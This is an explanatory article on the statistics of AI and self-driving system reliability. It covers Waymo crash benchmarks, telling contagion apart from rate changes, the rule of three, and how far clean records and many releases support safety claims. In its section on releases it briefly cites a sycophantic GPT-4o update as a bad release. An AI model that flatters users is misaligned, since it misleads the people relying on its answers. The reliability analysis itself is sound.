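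Waymo responds to worries about mix by also adjusting the human crash rates used for comparison. The method, from *Dynamic Benchmarks* (Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024), divides each city into cells of about half a square mile and weights the human crash rate in each cell by the miles Waymo drives there. Ride-hailing cars spend more time in dense districts, where people crash more often. When Waymo introduced the adjustment in October 2024, the human benchmark for injury crashes rose 29%, from 2.97 to 3.84 per million miles.

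Data from San Francisco show why the adjustment is useful. In the snapshot up to September 2025, which CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) describes, Waymo had 0.88 injury crashes per million miles there. In the next nine months it had 21 in 43.6 million miles, or 0.48 per million. This 45% fall looks like a large improvement in the cars.

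Over the same period, though, the human benchmark for Waymo's San Francisco driving dropped from 7.91 to 6.71. To lower the average that much, the benchmark for the new miles alone must have been about 5.6. Waymo had been expanding around the Bay Area and to airports, and seems to have added places where people crash less. Through September 2025, its cars had 11% as many injury crashes as the benchmark predicts for human drivers, and afterwards they had 8.5% as many. Chance could easily explain that difference. Easier streets could account for more than half of the apparent improvement, assuming that Waymo didn't also revise the benchmark in other ways.

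The adjustment changes only the benchmark, not Waymo's own rate, so the 0.67 still depends on the mix of cities. The overall percentage reduction also depends on the mix, because Waymo's advantage over human drivers varies from place to place. In June 2026 its cars had 90% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark in San Francisco but 65% fewer in Los Angeles. If Los Angeles had half of the miles, the overall reduction would drop from 82% to 78% with no change in any city. Comparing each city with its own past is therefore a better way to tell whether the cars have changed.

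The adjustment also doesn't account for when the cars drive. People crash more at night, especially at weekends, but the mileage data behind the benchmark are annual averages. In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues use a new source of mileage data to build benchmarks by hour and day. Until the published comparison includes these benchmarks, a move towards late-night trips could raise Waymo's crash rate without raising the benchmark it is compared with.

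The share of empty cars also affects the injury rate, because a crash involving an empty car has fewer people to injure. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 driverless Waymo cars in their sample were empty when they crashed. At most 6 of those 31 crashes injured anyone, compared with up to 15 of the 33 involving cars with passengers. If the service became busier and the share of crashes involving empty cars fell from nearly half to a third, injury crashes would rise by about 12%, even if the cars crashed as often as before.

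## Are bursts of failures contagion, or a rate that has moved?

A change in the failure rate affects how failure counts vary from day to day, even when the average hides it. If the rate rises halfway through a log, the bad days cluster in the second half, much as they would if each failure had set off others. When failures do set off others, a burst usually dies out by itself, and the remedy is to isolate the part that spreads errors. But if the rate has risen, the extra failures will continue until someone reverses the change.

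### One step in a log of independent failures

Suppose a system averages 2 failures a day for 100 days and then 6 a day for another 100 after an unrecorded change. The failures are independent throughout, so each day's count has a Poisson distribution. The mean for the whole log is 4 a day.

Poisson variation contributes 4 to the variance, the average of the two rates, 2 and 6. The rate is always 2 away from its mean, which adds another $2^2 = 4$. The total is 8, twice the mean, so the counts are overdispersed even though no failure causes another.

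Failures in the log also seem to depend on earlier failures. Two days close together nearly always fall in the same half of the log, so their expected counts are either both 2 above the mean or both 2 below it. The product of these deviations is 4 in either case, so the covariance is about 4. Dividing by the variance of 8 gives an autocorrelation of about 0.5. For days two weeks apart, it is still about 0.4.

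For several regimes, let $p_i$ be the share of days in regime $i$ and $\lambda_i$ its daily rate. Then

$$\bar\lambda = \sum_i p_i\lambda_i, \qquad V = \sum_i p_i(\lambda_i-\bar\lambda)^2,$$

$$\text{variance} = \bar\lambda + V, \qquad \rho(k) \approx \frac{V}{\bar\lambda+V},$$

where $\rho(k)$ is the autocorrelation at a gap of $k$ days, for gaps much shorter than the regimes. The same arithmetic made volatility look persistent after an unrecorded shift. The effect is weaker when failures are rare. The hospital whose error rate doubled at midyear would have a variance only 1.28 times the mean in its monthly counts, which nobody could detect in twelve months.

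Mistaking the step for contagion leads to a bad forecast. An operator who finds an autocorrelation of 0.5 from one day to the next might assume that half of any excess carries over. After a day with 6 failures, the operator would forecast 5 for the next day, 4.5 for the day after, and close to 4 within a week, but the correct forecast is 6 for every day.

### When failures do trigger failures

The standard model of contagion is the Hawkes process, which Alan Hawkes introduced in 1971. In its simplest form the failure rate is

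$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t_i<t} \frac{n}{\tau}\,e^{-(t-t_i)/\tau}.$$

Here $\mu$ is a constant background rate and the $t_i$ are the times of past failures. Each failure raises the rate at once by $n/\tau$, and the increase fades over a time of about $\tau$. Each failure directly triggers $n$ others on average, and statisticians call $n$ the branching ratio. The triggered failures can trigger more, so if $n$ is below 1, one spontaneous failure leads to a cluster of $1 + n + n^2 + \dots = 1/(1-n)$ failures on average, counting itself. The process is then stationary, and $n$ is also the share of all failures that earlier failures triggered. If $n$ is above 1, a single failure can start a cascade that never ends.

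If the counting windows are much longer than $\tau$, the variance of the counts is $1/(1-n)^2$ times their mean. An analyst who mistook the log with the step for a Hawkes process could use this formula to estimate $n$ from the variance, but the estimate would depend on the length of the windows.

| Length of window | Mean count | Variance | Variance ÷ mean | Implied share of triggered failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
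| 1 day | 4 | 8 | 2 | 29% |
| 7 days | 28 | 224 | 8 | 65% |
| 30 days | 120 | 3,720 | 31 | 82% |

The true share is zero. In a real Hawkes process, the ratio levels off once the windows are much longer than $\tau$, so a ratio that keeps growing in proportion to the window is a sign that the rate has moved. This check needs a long log, because 200 days contain only six full 30-day windows.

Fitting the model to exact failure times doesn't avoid the problem. Filimonov and Sornette (2013), in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, disputed a claim that nearly every price change in a stock index future was a reaction to earlier price changes, which would put $n$ close to 1. They replaced the real price changes with independent random events, using a constant rate within each trading day that matched that day's real activity. They then joined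 the days into two-month records covering 1998 to 2012 and fitted a Hawkes model. The true $n$ was zero, but the estimates were around 1. Without the shortened trading days, which are unusually quiet, the estimates were still above 0.8.

Smaller changes in the background rate can also inflate the estimate. When Filimonov and Sornette joined two simulated records that both had $n = 0.5$ but whose background rates differed by 40%, the estimate of $n$ for the joined record was 0.9. The model holds the background rate $\mu$ constant, so it can only fit a busy stretch as extra triggering. The usual check on the fit, which tests whether the model turns the failure times into a plain Poisson process, did not reveal the mistake.

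These simulations show that an estimate of $n$ near 1 can arise without contagion, but they don't rule out contagion in markets. Filimonov and Sornette estimated $n$ at 0.7 to 0.8 from records lasting tens of minutes at most. *Social feedback amplifies emotional language in online video live chats* (2024) reviews the dispute and reports that later studies that let the background rate vary over several months also found $n$ below 1.

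Contagion and change can also occur together, when the strength of the triggering changes. *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes* (2026) simulates records in which $n$ is normally 0.65 but rises to 1.35 for a short episode. The time average of $n$ is 0.79, but a model with constant $n$ gives a median estimate of 0.96. An operator who relied on that estimate would think the system was always close to a runaway cascade, when it was usually well below that threshold and exceeded it only during one short episode.

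### Errors that spread between a car's perception modules

The case for contagion is much stronger when engineers know how one error leads to another. In a self-driving car, for example, some modules detect objects in camera images and in lidar scans, which measure distance with laser light. A later localisation module works out where those objects are. If the camera module misses a cyclist, the localisation module may then misplace or lose the cyclist.

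*Reliability modeling for perception systems in autonomous vehicles* (2024), by Fenglian Pan and colleagues, models this spread. (Rong Pan, who led the study of California disengagements, is a different researcher.) Each module has a baseline rate of errors of its own, and errors in connected modules temporarily raise that rate. The follow-up by Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation*, uses this form for module $m$:

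$$\lambda_m(t) = \lambda_m^0 + \sum_{u}\;\sum_{t_j^u<t} \alpha_{mu}\,\beta_{mu}\,e^{-\beta_{mu}(t-t_j^u)}.$$

The first sum runs over the modules $u$ in the previous stage and the second over their past errors, at times $t_j^u$. Each error in module $u$ triggers $\alpha_{mu}$ errors in module $m$ on average, and $\beta_{mu}$ sets how fast the effect fades. Errors pass only forward from stage to stage, so they can't cascade endlessly as they can in a Hawkes process with $n$ above 1.

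In one of their simulations, two detection modules each make 0.2 errors per unit of time, the localisation module makes 0.5 of its own, and both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are 0.3. The localisation module's total rate is therefore $0.5 + 2\times0.2\times0.3 = 0.62$, and about a fifth of its errors came from upstream, but the log doesn't record which ones. The fitting procedure gives each error a probability of being local, equal to the baseline rate divided by the total rate at that moment. It then re-estimates the parameters from those probabilities and repeats both steps until the parameter estimates converge.

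Estimating triggering this way takes a lot of data. With about 3,100 localisation errors and 2,000 detection errors, the estimates of $\alpha$ still had standard deviations of 12% to 16%, so an operator with thirty failures cannot use this method.

The researchers also tested the model in a driving simulator. They made the detection modules fail at rates typical of snow, rain or fog, fitted the model to the first 180 seconds of each run, and predicted the number of localisation errors in the last 20 seconds. The model did much better than ordinary models with a constant rate or a smooth trend when the bad weather was intermittent, and about as well as they did when it lasted for the whole run.

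But changing weather also changes the failure rate. The triggering model did better because it used the record of upstream errors, which rose and fell with the weather, while the other models used only the localisation errors. The researchers knew that errors were spreading because they had introduced them upstream. On a real road, fog might impair several stages directly, and if nobody logged the fog, the model would misclassify the coinciding errors as spread from one stage to another.

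A controlled test can separate contagion from a changed rate. *Quantifying Error Propagation in Multi-Stage Perception System of Autonomous Vehicles* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, first estimated a stage's own error rate from runs with no faults upstream, then estimated the triggering. The makers of AI agents could do the same by giving one agent clean inputs and then faulty ones. They can't yet rely on field data. Pan and colleagues point out in their survey of AI reliability that nobody has published a long field log of AI agents with the detail and exposure needed to estimate triggering.

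### Disengagements in California

The 479 Californian disengagements in the same survey are a real case in which the counts vary too much and nobody knows why. For company $m$ in month $t$, the model is

$$N_{mt} \sim \text{Poisson}\!\left(e^{\alpha_m+\beta_m t}\,x_{mt}\right),$$

where $x_{mt}$ is the number of miles driven. The slope $\beta_m$ is the monthly change in the logarithm of the rate, so a negative slope means that the cars were improving.

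To measure overdispersion, Pan and colleagues squared the gap between each month's actual and fitted counts, divided it by the fitted count, and added up the results. They then divided the total by the number of months minus the number of fitted parameters to get $\phi$, which should be about 1 if the counts are Poisson around the trend. If $\phi$ is larger, the standard error of the slope is too small, and multiplying it by $\sqrt\phi$ corrects for the extra variation.

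| Company | Slope per month | $\phi$ | Corrected standard error | Slope ÷ error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | −0.021 | 2.03 | 0.016 | −1.3 |
| Cruise | −0.072 | 1.09 | 0.012 | −6.0 |
| Pony AI | −0.146 | 2.99 | 0.042 | −3.5 |
| Zoox | +0.008 | 1.12 | 0.023 | +0.3 |

Before the correction, Waymo's slope was 1.9 standard errors below zero (with a standard error of 0.011), just short of the 1.96 that a 5% test requires. After the correction, the slope was 1.3 standard errors below zero, and its 95% interval ran from a 70% fall in Waymo's rate over the two years to a 27% rise. Pan and colleagues sensibly conclude that Waymo's record called for more monitoring rather than a report of progress.

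Cruise's improvement is clear either way. Its pooled rate is 0.120 disengagements per 1,000 miles. If its cars drove the same distance every month, a slope of −0.072 gives a fitted rate of about 0.046 in the last month, November 2019, which makes the pooled rate about 2.6 times the fitted rate for that month.

The correction allows for Waymo's extra variation but doesn't explain it. Waymo averaged about nine disengagements a month. A $\phi$ of 2 could mean that each disengagement led to 0.3 others on average, for instance because several cars met the same roadworks. It could equally mean that failures were independent but the monthly rate varied between about 6 and 12. Pan and colleagues mention clusters, changes in the fleet and changes of route as possible causes, but monthly totals can't distinguish between them.

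Records for individual vehicles would help. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021), an earlier study of California disengagements, includes a model in which some vehicles have persistently higher rates than others. If such vehicles drove most of the miles in some months, the monthly totals would be overdispersed even without contagion or a change in any car's failure rate.

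### How a correction for dependence can hide the change

Multiplying by $\sqrt\phi$ corrects for excess variance but not for correlation between one period and the next. Econometricians usually handle correlation by replacing the variance with the long-run variance,

$$\hat\gamma(0) + 2\sum_{k=1}^{L} w_k\,\hat\gamma(k),$$

where $\hat\gamma(k)$ is the estimated covariance between counts $k$ periods apart and the weights $w_k$ fall gradually towards zero at the longest gap, $L$. If one failure does lead to others, the counts contain less information than they seem to, and this formula widens the standard error accordingly.

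Estimating the long-run variance by summing covariances across time gaps gives too large a value when the failure rate has changed. Casini, Deng and Perron (2021), in *Theory of Low Frequency Contamination from Nonstationarity and Misspecification*, prove that changes over time add the same positive amount to the estimated covariance at every gap. In many cases this amount doesn't shrink as the record grows. Each additional gap in the sum therefore inflates the estimate further, and tests that use it lose power to detect the change in the rate.

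In the 200-day log, the failure rate is 4 a day higher in the second half than in the first. The correct standard error of that difference is 0.28, so the change is 14 standard errors and beyond doubt. But an analyst who computes the long-run variance over the whole log, with gaps of up to 30 days and the common triangular weights, gets about 109 instead of the correct 4. The standard error is then about 1.5, and the change is only 2.7 standard errors, or 2.2 with gaps of up to 60 days.

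A bigger change in the rate wouldn't raise the score much, because it also increases the standard error almost in proportion. With gaps of up to 30 days, even a jump from 2 failures a day to 600 would give a score of only 2.8.

Casini and colleagues recommend computing the covariances within short blocks of time, measuring deviations from each block's own average, and then averaging the results. The step doesn't affect blocks that lie entirely before or after it. This method misses contagion that lasts longer than a block, so the blocks have to be longer than any plausible chain of failures.

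Waymo's corrected error of 0.016 may have a milder form of the same problem. If its disengagement rate rose and fell in ways that a steady trend can't follow, those movements are part of the 2.03, and the larger error would partly measure how poorly a steady trend fits the rate. That is a good reason not to claim steady improvement, but it isn't evidence that the rate stayed the same.

### Telling the explanations apart

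The simplest check is to split the log at known release dates and see whether the overdispersion survives within each release.

Suppose a release was in use for $r$ periods, with $N_i$ failures and exposure $x_i$ in period $i$, and let $\hat\lambda$ be its pooled rate. The dispersion statistic is

$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \frac{(N_i-\hat\lambda x_i)^2}{\hat\lambda x_i}.$$

If failures are independent and the rate is constant within the release, $D$ has roughly a chi-square distribution with $r-1$ degrees of freedom, provided the expected counts aren't tiny. For the whole 200-day log, $D$ would be about 400, above the 5% limit of 233. If the step coincided with a release, splitting the log there would give each half a $D$ of about 99, below its limit of 123. If the overdispersion came instead from failures that triggered others within hours, each half would have a $D$ of about 200, and splitting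 the log would explain none of the overdispersion.

Currency traders' orders are a real case in which the persistence remained after the data were split into days. Buy orders tend to follow buy orders for long stretches, and other researchers had argued that this apparent long memory came mostly from joining trading days with different properties. Gould, Porter and Howison (2015), in *The Long Memory of Order Flow in the Foreign Exchange Spot Market*, could analyse each day separately because they had at least two million new orders a day for each of three currency pairs. They found long memory of about the same strength within single days as across them, so joining the days could not be the cause.

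Few AI operators have that many failures per release. When releases are short, the operator can add up $D$ and the degrees of freedom across all of them to test for clustering without assuming that the releases share a rate. The operator should choose the split dates from release records, not failure counts, because anyone who searches for the best place to cut will find an apparent step even in pure noise. The pieces also shouldn't be too short. When Fenglian Pan and colleagues cut their simulated record into pieces only about three times as long as the triggering effect lasted, the estimate of $\alpha$ fell from 0.30 to 0.25, because some errors and the errors they triggered were in different pieces.

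The dispersion statistic ignores the order of the periods, so it can't distinguish a steady rise from scattered bad weeks. The Laplace trend test can. If the rate is constant, $N$ failures are equally likely to fall anywhere in a total exposure $T$, so their average position should be close to $T/2$. With $s_i$ as the exposure accumulated by the time of failure $i$, the test statistic is

$$U = \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i s_i - \frac{T}{2}}{T/\sqrt{12N}}.$$

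At the 5% level, $U$ above 1.96 indicates a rising rate and $U$ below −1.96 a falling one. Measuring position by exposure keeps growth in use from looking like a rising failure rate. In the 200-day log, with equal use every day, about 800 failures have an average position of day 125, which gives $U \approx 12$. For the hospital whose error rate doubled at midyear, the 30 errors have an average position of draft 7,000 of 12,000 if they were spread evenly within each half, which gives $U \approx 1.6$. With so few errors, even a doubling of the rate can fall short of significance.

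The test can miss a rise that later reverses, because failures in the middle of the log leave the average position unchanged. Clusters also make large values of $U$ more common when there is no trend. Dividing $U$ by the square root of the dispersion ratio corrects for this, but the ratio should be calculated within releases, because a ratio from the whole log would include the change the test is meant to detect.

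Running the test within each release helps interpret any overdispersion that remains. A large $U$ means the rate probably moved again between releases, perhaps because of new users or a serving fault. If $U$ is near zero and the dispersion ratio levels off as the windows get longer, short-lived clusters are more likely.

Failures can also cluster without one causing the next, as when Anthropic's routing error gave some users several poor answers in a row. Counting affected conversations instead of poor answers would remove most of that clustering. If bursts remain, the operator can plant a single error in a test copy of the system and see whether others follow.

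## What does a long record without serious failures prove?

An operator can look for clusters and trends only in failures that have occurred, and many logs contain no serious ones. Suppose the hospital also checks whether an error in any of the year's 12,000 drafts contributed to a patient's death, and finds none that did. The pooled rate of fatal errors is then zero, but this record can only rule out high true rates. Which rates it rules out depends on its length and on how much of it comes from the system now in use.

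### The rule of three

Let $p$ be the chance that a draft contains a fatal error. If $p$ is the same for every draft and the drafts are independent, the chance of $n$ drafts without a fatal error is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a record this clean would have had only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} = \frac{2.996}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

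Statisticians call this the rule of three. The approximation is within about 5% once $n$ reaches 30. (The two-sided interval used earlier would give 3.7 instead of 3, because it leaves only 2.5% on each side.)

For the hospital, the upper bound is 3/12,000, or one fatal error per 4,000 drafts. At that rate, the hospital should expect three fatal errors in the coming year. If doctors would trace only half of the resulting deaths back to the draft, the bound doubles to one in 2,000.

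The derivation assumes a constant rate when it multiplies $1-p$ by itself $n$ times, but this matters little for a bound on the past record. If the chance of failure varied from draft to draft around an average $\bar p$, a clean record would be at most as likely as $(1-\bar p)^n$, so $3/n$ would still be a valid upper bound on the average over the record. The hospital does need a constant rate when it applies the bound to next month. If it switched models after eleven months, the new model has written only 1,000 drafts, so its own bound is 3 per 1,000.

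Even the bound on the past average assumes that drafts fail independently. If drafts came in batches of ten that were either all sound or all fatally wrong, the hospital would have only 1,200 independent trials, and the bound would be ten times as high.

### The chance of another clean year

Operators often want to know how long a clean record will last. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, answered this with Bayesian statistics, which starts from a prior (a probability distribution over the possible failure rates) and updates it with the data. They used a flat prior, which gives every rate $\lambda$ the same weight. After an exposure $t_0$ without failure, the updated distribution is $t_0e^{-\lambda t_0}$, and the chance of surviving a further $t$ is

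$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\; t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}\,d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

Setting $t=t_0$ gives one half, so a system that has run without failure for a year, or for a century, has an even chance of running that long again without one. For the hospital, the chance of no failure stays at 95% or higher only for the next $t_0/19$, or about 630 drafts, which is less than three weeks of use.

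This result assumes that one failure rate held throughout the past (the factor $e^{-\lambda t_0}$) and that the same rate will hold in the future (the factor $e^{-\lambda t}$). A new release breaks the second assumption even if the first was exactly right.

The flat prior is strange because it treats a rate between 0 and 1 failure per hour as equally likely as a rate between 1,000 and 1,001. Littlewood and Strigini admitted that it was unrealistic and also tried priors that reflected real confidence in the system. In one example, a system must have an even chance of running for a million hours, and it has passed 1,000 hours of testing. An observer who gives it that even chance after the test must have given it a 46% chance beforehand, so the test raised the estimate by only four percentage points.

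An airliner's critical systems must have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the rule of three, testing alone could establish this only after three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years on one aircraft.

### 275 million miles

The best-known use of this arithmetic for AI is in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016). The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were at least as safe, the cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death ($3/(1.09\times10^{-8})$). Google's fleet, which later became Waymo, then had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would have needed 12.5 years to cover the required distance.

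Lack of mileage is no longer the obstacle. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) puts its pace at about 50 million miles a quarter, so the total would have passed 275 million in early July.

But at least two people died in crashes involving Waymos during those miles. In January 2025 a speeding car hit several vehicles waiting at a light in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a man in one of the other vehicles. In September 2025 a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo and died after a third vehicle hit him. There may have been other deaths, though not many, since Waymo reports 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or worse per million miles, which implies between two and four such crashes in 271.3 million miles.

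With two deaths instead of none, the 3 in the rule of three becomes 6.3. The upper bound on Waymo's death rate is then 2.3 per 100 million miles, about twice the human rate of 1.09. Lowering the bound to the human rate would take a total of about 578 million miles without a third death. The comparison puts Waymo at a disadvantage because the human rate counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash, while Waymo's count includes every death in a crash involving one of its cars. But it also favors Waymo, because the human rate includes fast rural roads, where deaths are more common than on city streets.

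The calculation also requires a single failure rate for all 275 million miles. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, objects that the software and vehicles change constantly, so the technology may differ from what it was when the cars drove many of those miles. Between August 2025 and July 2026 alone, Waymo made at least four changes to its software or operating rules: the release that introduced the school bus fault, the repair of that fault, the new handling of power cuts, and corrections after freeway incidents in May. Most of Waymo's miles are recent, so these changes split the most informative part of the record into periods that may have different failure rates.

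If each version lasted three months and drove 50 million miles without a death, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 6 deaths per 100 million miles. That is more than five times the human rate, and the mileage count would restart at zero with the next version.

### Forty good releases

A log that spans many releases is a sample of both requests and releases. We can use the requests to estimate how often the current release fails, and the releases to estimate how often a new one is bad.

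Take a service that handles 10 million requests a day and replaces its model every 16 days. After 40 releases it has handled 6.4 billion requests, and suppose none caused a serious failure. Applying the rule of three to the requests gives an upper bound of about one failure per two billion. For the chance $r$ that the next release is bad, the sample size is 40:

$$r \le 1-0.05^{1/40} = 7.2\%.$$

This formula doesn't include the number of requests, so the bound would still be 7.2% if the service had handled a thousand times as many.

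The expected failure rate after the next release is

$$(1-r)\,p_{\text{good}} + r\,p_{\text{bad}},$$

where $p_{\text{good}}$ and $p_{\text{bad}}$ are the failure rates of good and bad releases. If a bad release fails once per 1,000 requests and $r$ is 7.2%, the second term is 72 per million, which is about 150,000 times the bound calculated from requests. Nothing in the log rules this out. An operator who can see failures would quickly withdraw such a release, because it would cause about seven a minute. A release that fails once per 100 million requests is harder to catch, since it would cause only one or two failures before its replacement arrived.

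A bad release can also have a clean record by chance. If the hospital switched models every 16 days, each would write about 530 drafts. A model that made one fatal error per 1,000 drafts would have a 59% chance of making none in that time. After 40 clean releases, the upper bound on the chance that the next one is that bad would be about 18%, not 7.2%.

Both figures assume that every release has the same chance of being bad and that one bad release doesn't make another more likely. Littlewood and Strigini made the same assumption about a development method that had succeeded $n$ times in a row. Assuming no prior knowledge of the method's success rate, they put the chance of another success at $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After 40 good releases, this gives a central estimate of 2.4% for the chance that the next is bad, compared with the cautious bound of 7.2%.

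They expected the assumption to be too optimistic and pointed out that nobody had a convincing measure of how similar two software products are. Logs usually mix small patches with entirely new models. If only five of the 40 releases were new models, and the next release is also a new model, the relevant sample is five and the bound rises to 45%. Littlewood and Strigini note that even small repairs can be dangerous, because there is no limit to how much a bad fix can increase the failure rate.

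Heavy use doesn't enlarge the sample for estimating whether the next update will be bad. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, but GPT-4o had only five major updates. Even if the sycophantic update was the only bad one, the upper bound on the chance that the next is bad is 66%.

### The peso problem

A clean record can also mislead when nothing about the system has changed. Economists call one version of this the peso problem. From April 1954 to August 1976, Mexico held its currency at 12.50 pesos to the dollar, but peso deposits paid more interest than dollar deposits. People who held pesos collected the difference each year and lost nothing. Anyone who tested the record up to mid-1976 would have found investors repeatedly expecting a fall that never came, and might have concluded that the investors were irrational. On 31 August 1976 the government let the peso float, and it soon traded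 at about 20 to the dollar, a loss of more than a third.

Suppose investors had believed that such a fall had a 5% chance of happening each year. Their expected loss would have been about 1.9% a year, so that much extra interest would have fairly compensated them for the risk. The chance of 22 years without a fall would still have been $0.95^{22}$, or 32%. By the same calculation as for releases, 22 years without a fall rule out only annual chances above 12.7%.

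The annual chance of a devaluation is constant in this example, so there is no drift for a test to detect. The sample lacks a rare regime that accounts for most of the risk. A model that allows the failure rate to switch between regimes doesn't solve this, because the log has no data on how bad an unseen regime would be. Investors had other evidence, such as Mexico's inflation and its government's debts. An operator also needs evidence from outside the log, such as deliberate tests of rare conditions or incidents elsewhere.

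Waymo's freeway service is a similar case, though the warning came before any serious harm. Sataua reports that Waymo began offering freeway trips in California in November 2025, paused them in May 2026 after its cars entered construction zones, and gradually resumed them from late July after making changes. On 5 November three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101, and in a separate incident a car tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. Six days later the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety".

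According to Waymo, these incidents caused no collisions or injuries. The company could also point to its low injury crash rate over more than 270 million miles. But few of those miles were probably driven beside a freeway closure, where a wrong turn could kill a road worker, so the overall rate was weak evidence about that risk. The regulator had direct evidence of how the cars behaved there, so it was reasonable to act before anyone was hurt.

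### When a constant rate is a fair assumption

Calculating with a constant failure rate is still useful. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, agrees that the assumption is normally wrong but defends it as a best case, because it treats every mile in the record as relevant evidence about the current car. A safety claim that fails under this assumption will also fail under more realistic ones, though a claim that passes may still be false. For example, a vendor can't justify a claim of one fatal error per million drafts with a record of 12,000 clean ones, because even the most favourable calculation gives only one per 4,000.

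Strigini also defends Kalra and Paddock against the complaint that a hundred test cars was an absurdly small fleet. They were asking how to judge a car before allowing it into mass use, and a huge fleet can collect miles quickly only after someone has decided to let it onto the roads.

Safety standards accept a clean history as positive evidence. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) notes that "proven in use" arguments are part of IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, and EN 50129, a standard for railway signalling. IEC 61508 requires that the component have a clearly limited function, that its history come from one specific configuration under conditions close to those of the intended use, and that there was a reliable way of detecting failures.

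Fixed software and representative test demands do much to keep the failure rate constant. Suppose a reactor's emergency shutdown system must fail on fewer than one in 10,000 demands. By the rule of three, 30,000 tests without a failure would be enough, which is feasible. Littlewood and Strigini report that British nuclear guidelines didn't let anyone assume a failure probability below one in 10,000 for safety-critical software.

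Systems that run continuously are harder to assess this way. The second of the standard's four safety levels requires less than one dangerous failure per million hours, so demonstrating it would take three million hours without such a failure, or about 340 years for a single unit. Ladkin (2025), in *FOSDEM talk by Paul Sherwood*, reads Littlewood and Strigini as showing that statistics cannot establish the top three levels in advance. Statistics can confirm those levels in hindsight, but usually only after years or decades of operation.

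Most deployed AI systems don't meet the conditions. A general-purpose language model has no clearly limited function, and its operator may replace it within weeks. The requirement for similar conditions of use is also harder to satisfy than it sounds. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. It scores 94% on a test set that is mostly cats and 86% on one that is mostly dogs, but would score 90.7% on Germany's actual mix of the two. Similarly, an excellent record in a hospital with tidy notes can overstate how well a system would perform in a hospital with messier ones.

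Zhao and colleagues offer a different defence of assuming a constant failure rate, specific to self-driving cars. A car's machine-learning software may change often, but a simpler safety system behind it, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, can stay the same. If this backup catches most dangerous errors, the car's overall failure rate may stay roughly constant, and the assumption is then acceptable as a first approximation. They caution that new software changes which errors the backup has to catch. An earlier study found a fairly steady accident rate among self-driving cars, but they don't consider that enough to justify the assumption.

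The defence is more convincing for collisions than for other failures. Waymo's injury crash rate changed only moderately between 2025 and 2026. But the August 2025 release made some of its cars drive past stopped school buses, and no backup prevented it. A system built to avoid imminent collisions is unlikely to intervene when the road ahead is clear.

### Adding prior evidence cautiously

A calculation based only on miles driven leaves out evidence gathered before the car went on the road, such as simulations, design reviews and tests of the backup system. Bayesian statistics can include this evidence through the prior, but a complete prior requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and most of those numbers would be guesses. When the record contains no failures, these guesses can determine the result.

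Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. The assessor states only what they can defend, such as 90% confidence that the car is at least a hundred times safer than a human driver. Many priors fit that statement, and the method finds the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

Let $p$ be the human death rate per mile, $\epsilon = p/100$ the developer's goal, and $\theta$ the prior confidence that the car meets the goal. For a record of $n$ miles without a death, the worst prior puts all of $\theta$ at $\epsilon$ itself, so that a good car is only just good enough. It puts the remaining $1-\theta$ barely above $p$, where an unsafe car has the best chance of producing a clean record by luck. The confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human is then

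$$\frac{\theta e^{-\epsilon n}}{\theta e^{-\epsilon n} + (1-\theta)e^{-pn}}.$$

Setting this to 95% and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{1}{p-\epsilon}\,\ln\frac{19(1-\theta)}{\theta}.$$

With $p = 1.09\times10^{-8}$ and $\theta = 0.9$, the answer is 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. If the assessor starts with only 10% confidence that the car meets the goal, it rises to 476 million.

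The method is conservative except in taking the assessor's initial claim as given. An assessor who claims 90% confidence without good reason will get a required mileage that is dangerously low, and the formula will not reveal the mistake. The method also assumes a constant failure rate and independent miles. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) drops the independence assumption and finds that additional clean tests can eventually reduce confidence in a system that is certain to contain some fault. This happens because an extremely long run of successes starts to suggest that the tests are repeating one another and so provide little information. If the system might be free of faults, that possibility explains the long run equally well, and confidence holds up.

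Zhao and colleagues add a second judgement for a new version of the software, the assessor's confidence that it is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old version has driven its 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. With 99% confidence it needs about 19 million, and with 80% about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed. The developer's 90% confidence in meeting the goal applied to the old version, and the assessor can apply it to the new one only as far as they trust the comparison. At 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo would take about five weeks to drive 19 million miles and about ten months to drive 170 million, which is longer than many versions are likely to last.

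## How soon can a change be detected, and how much history should an estimate use?

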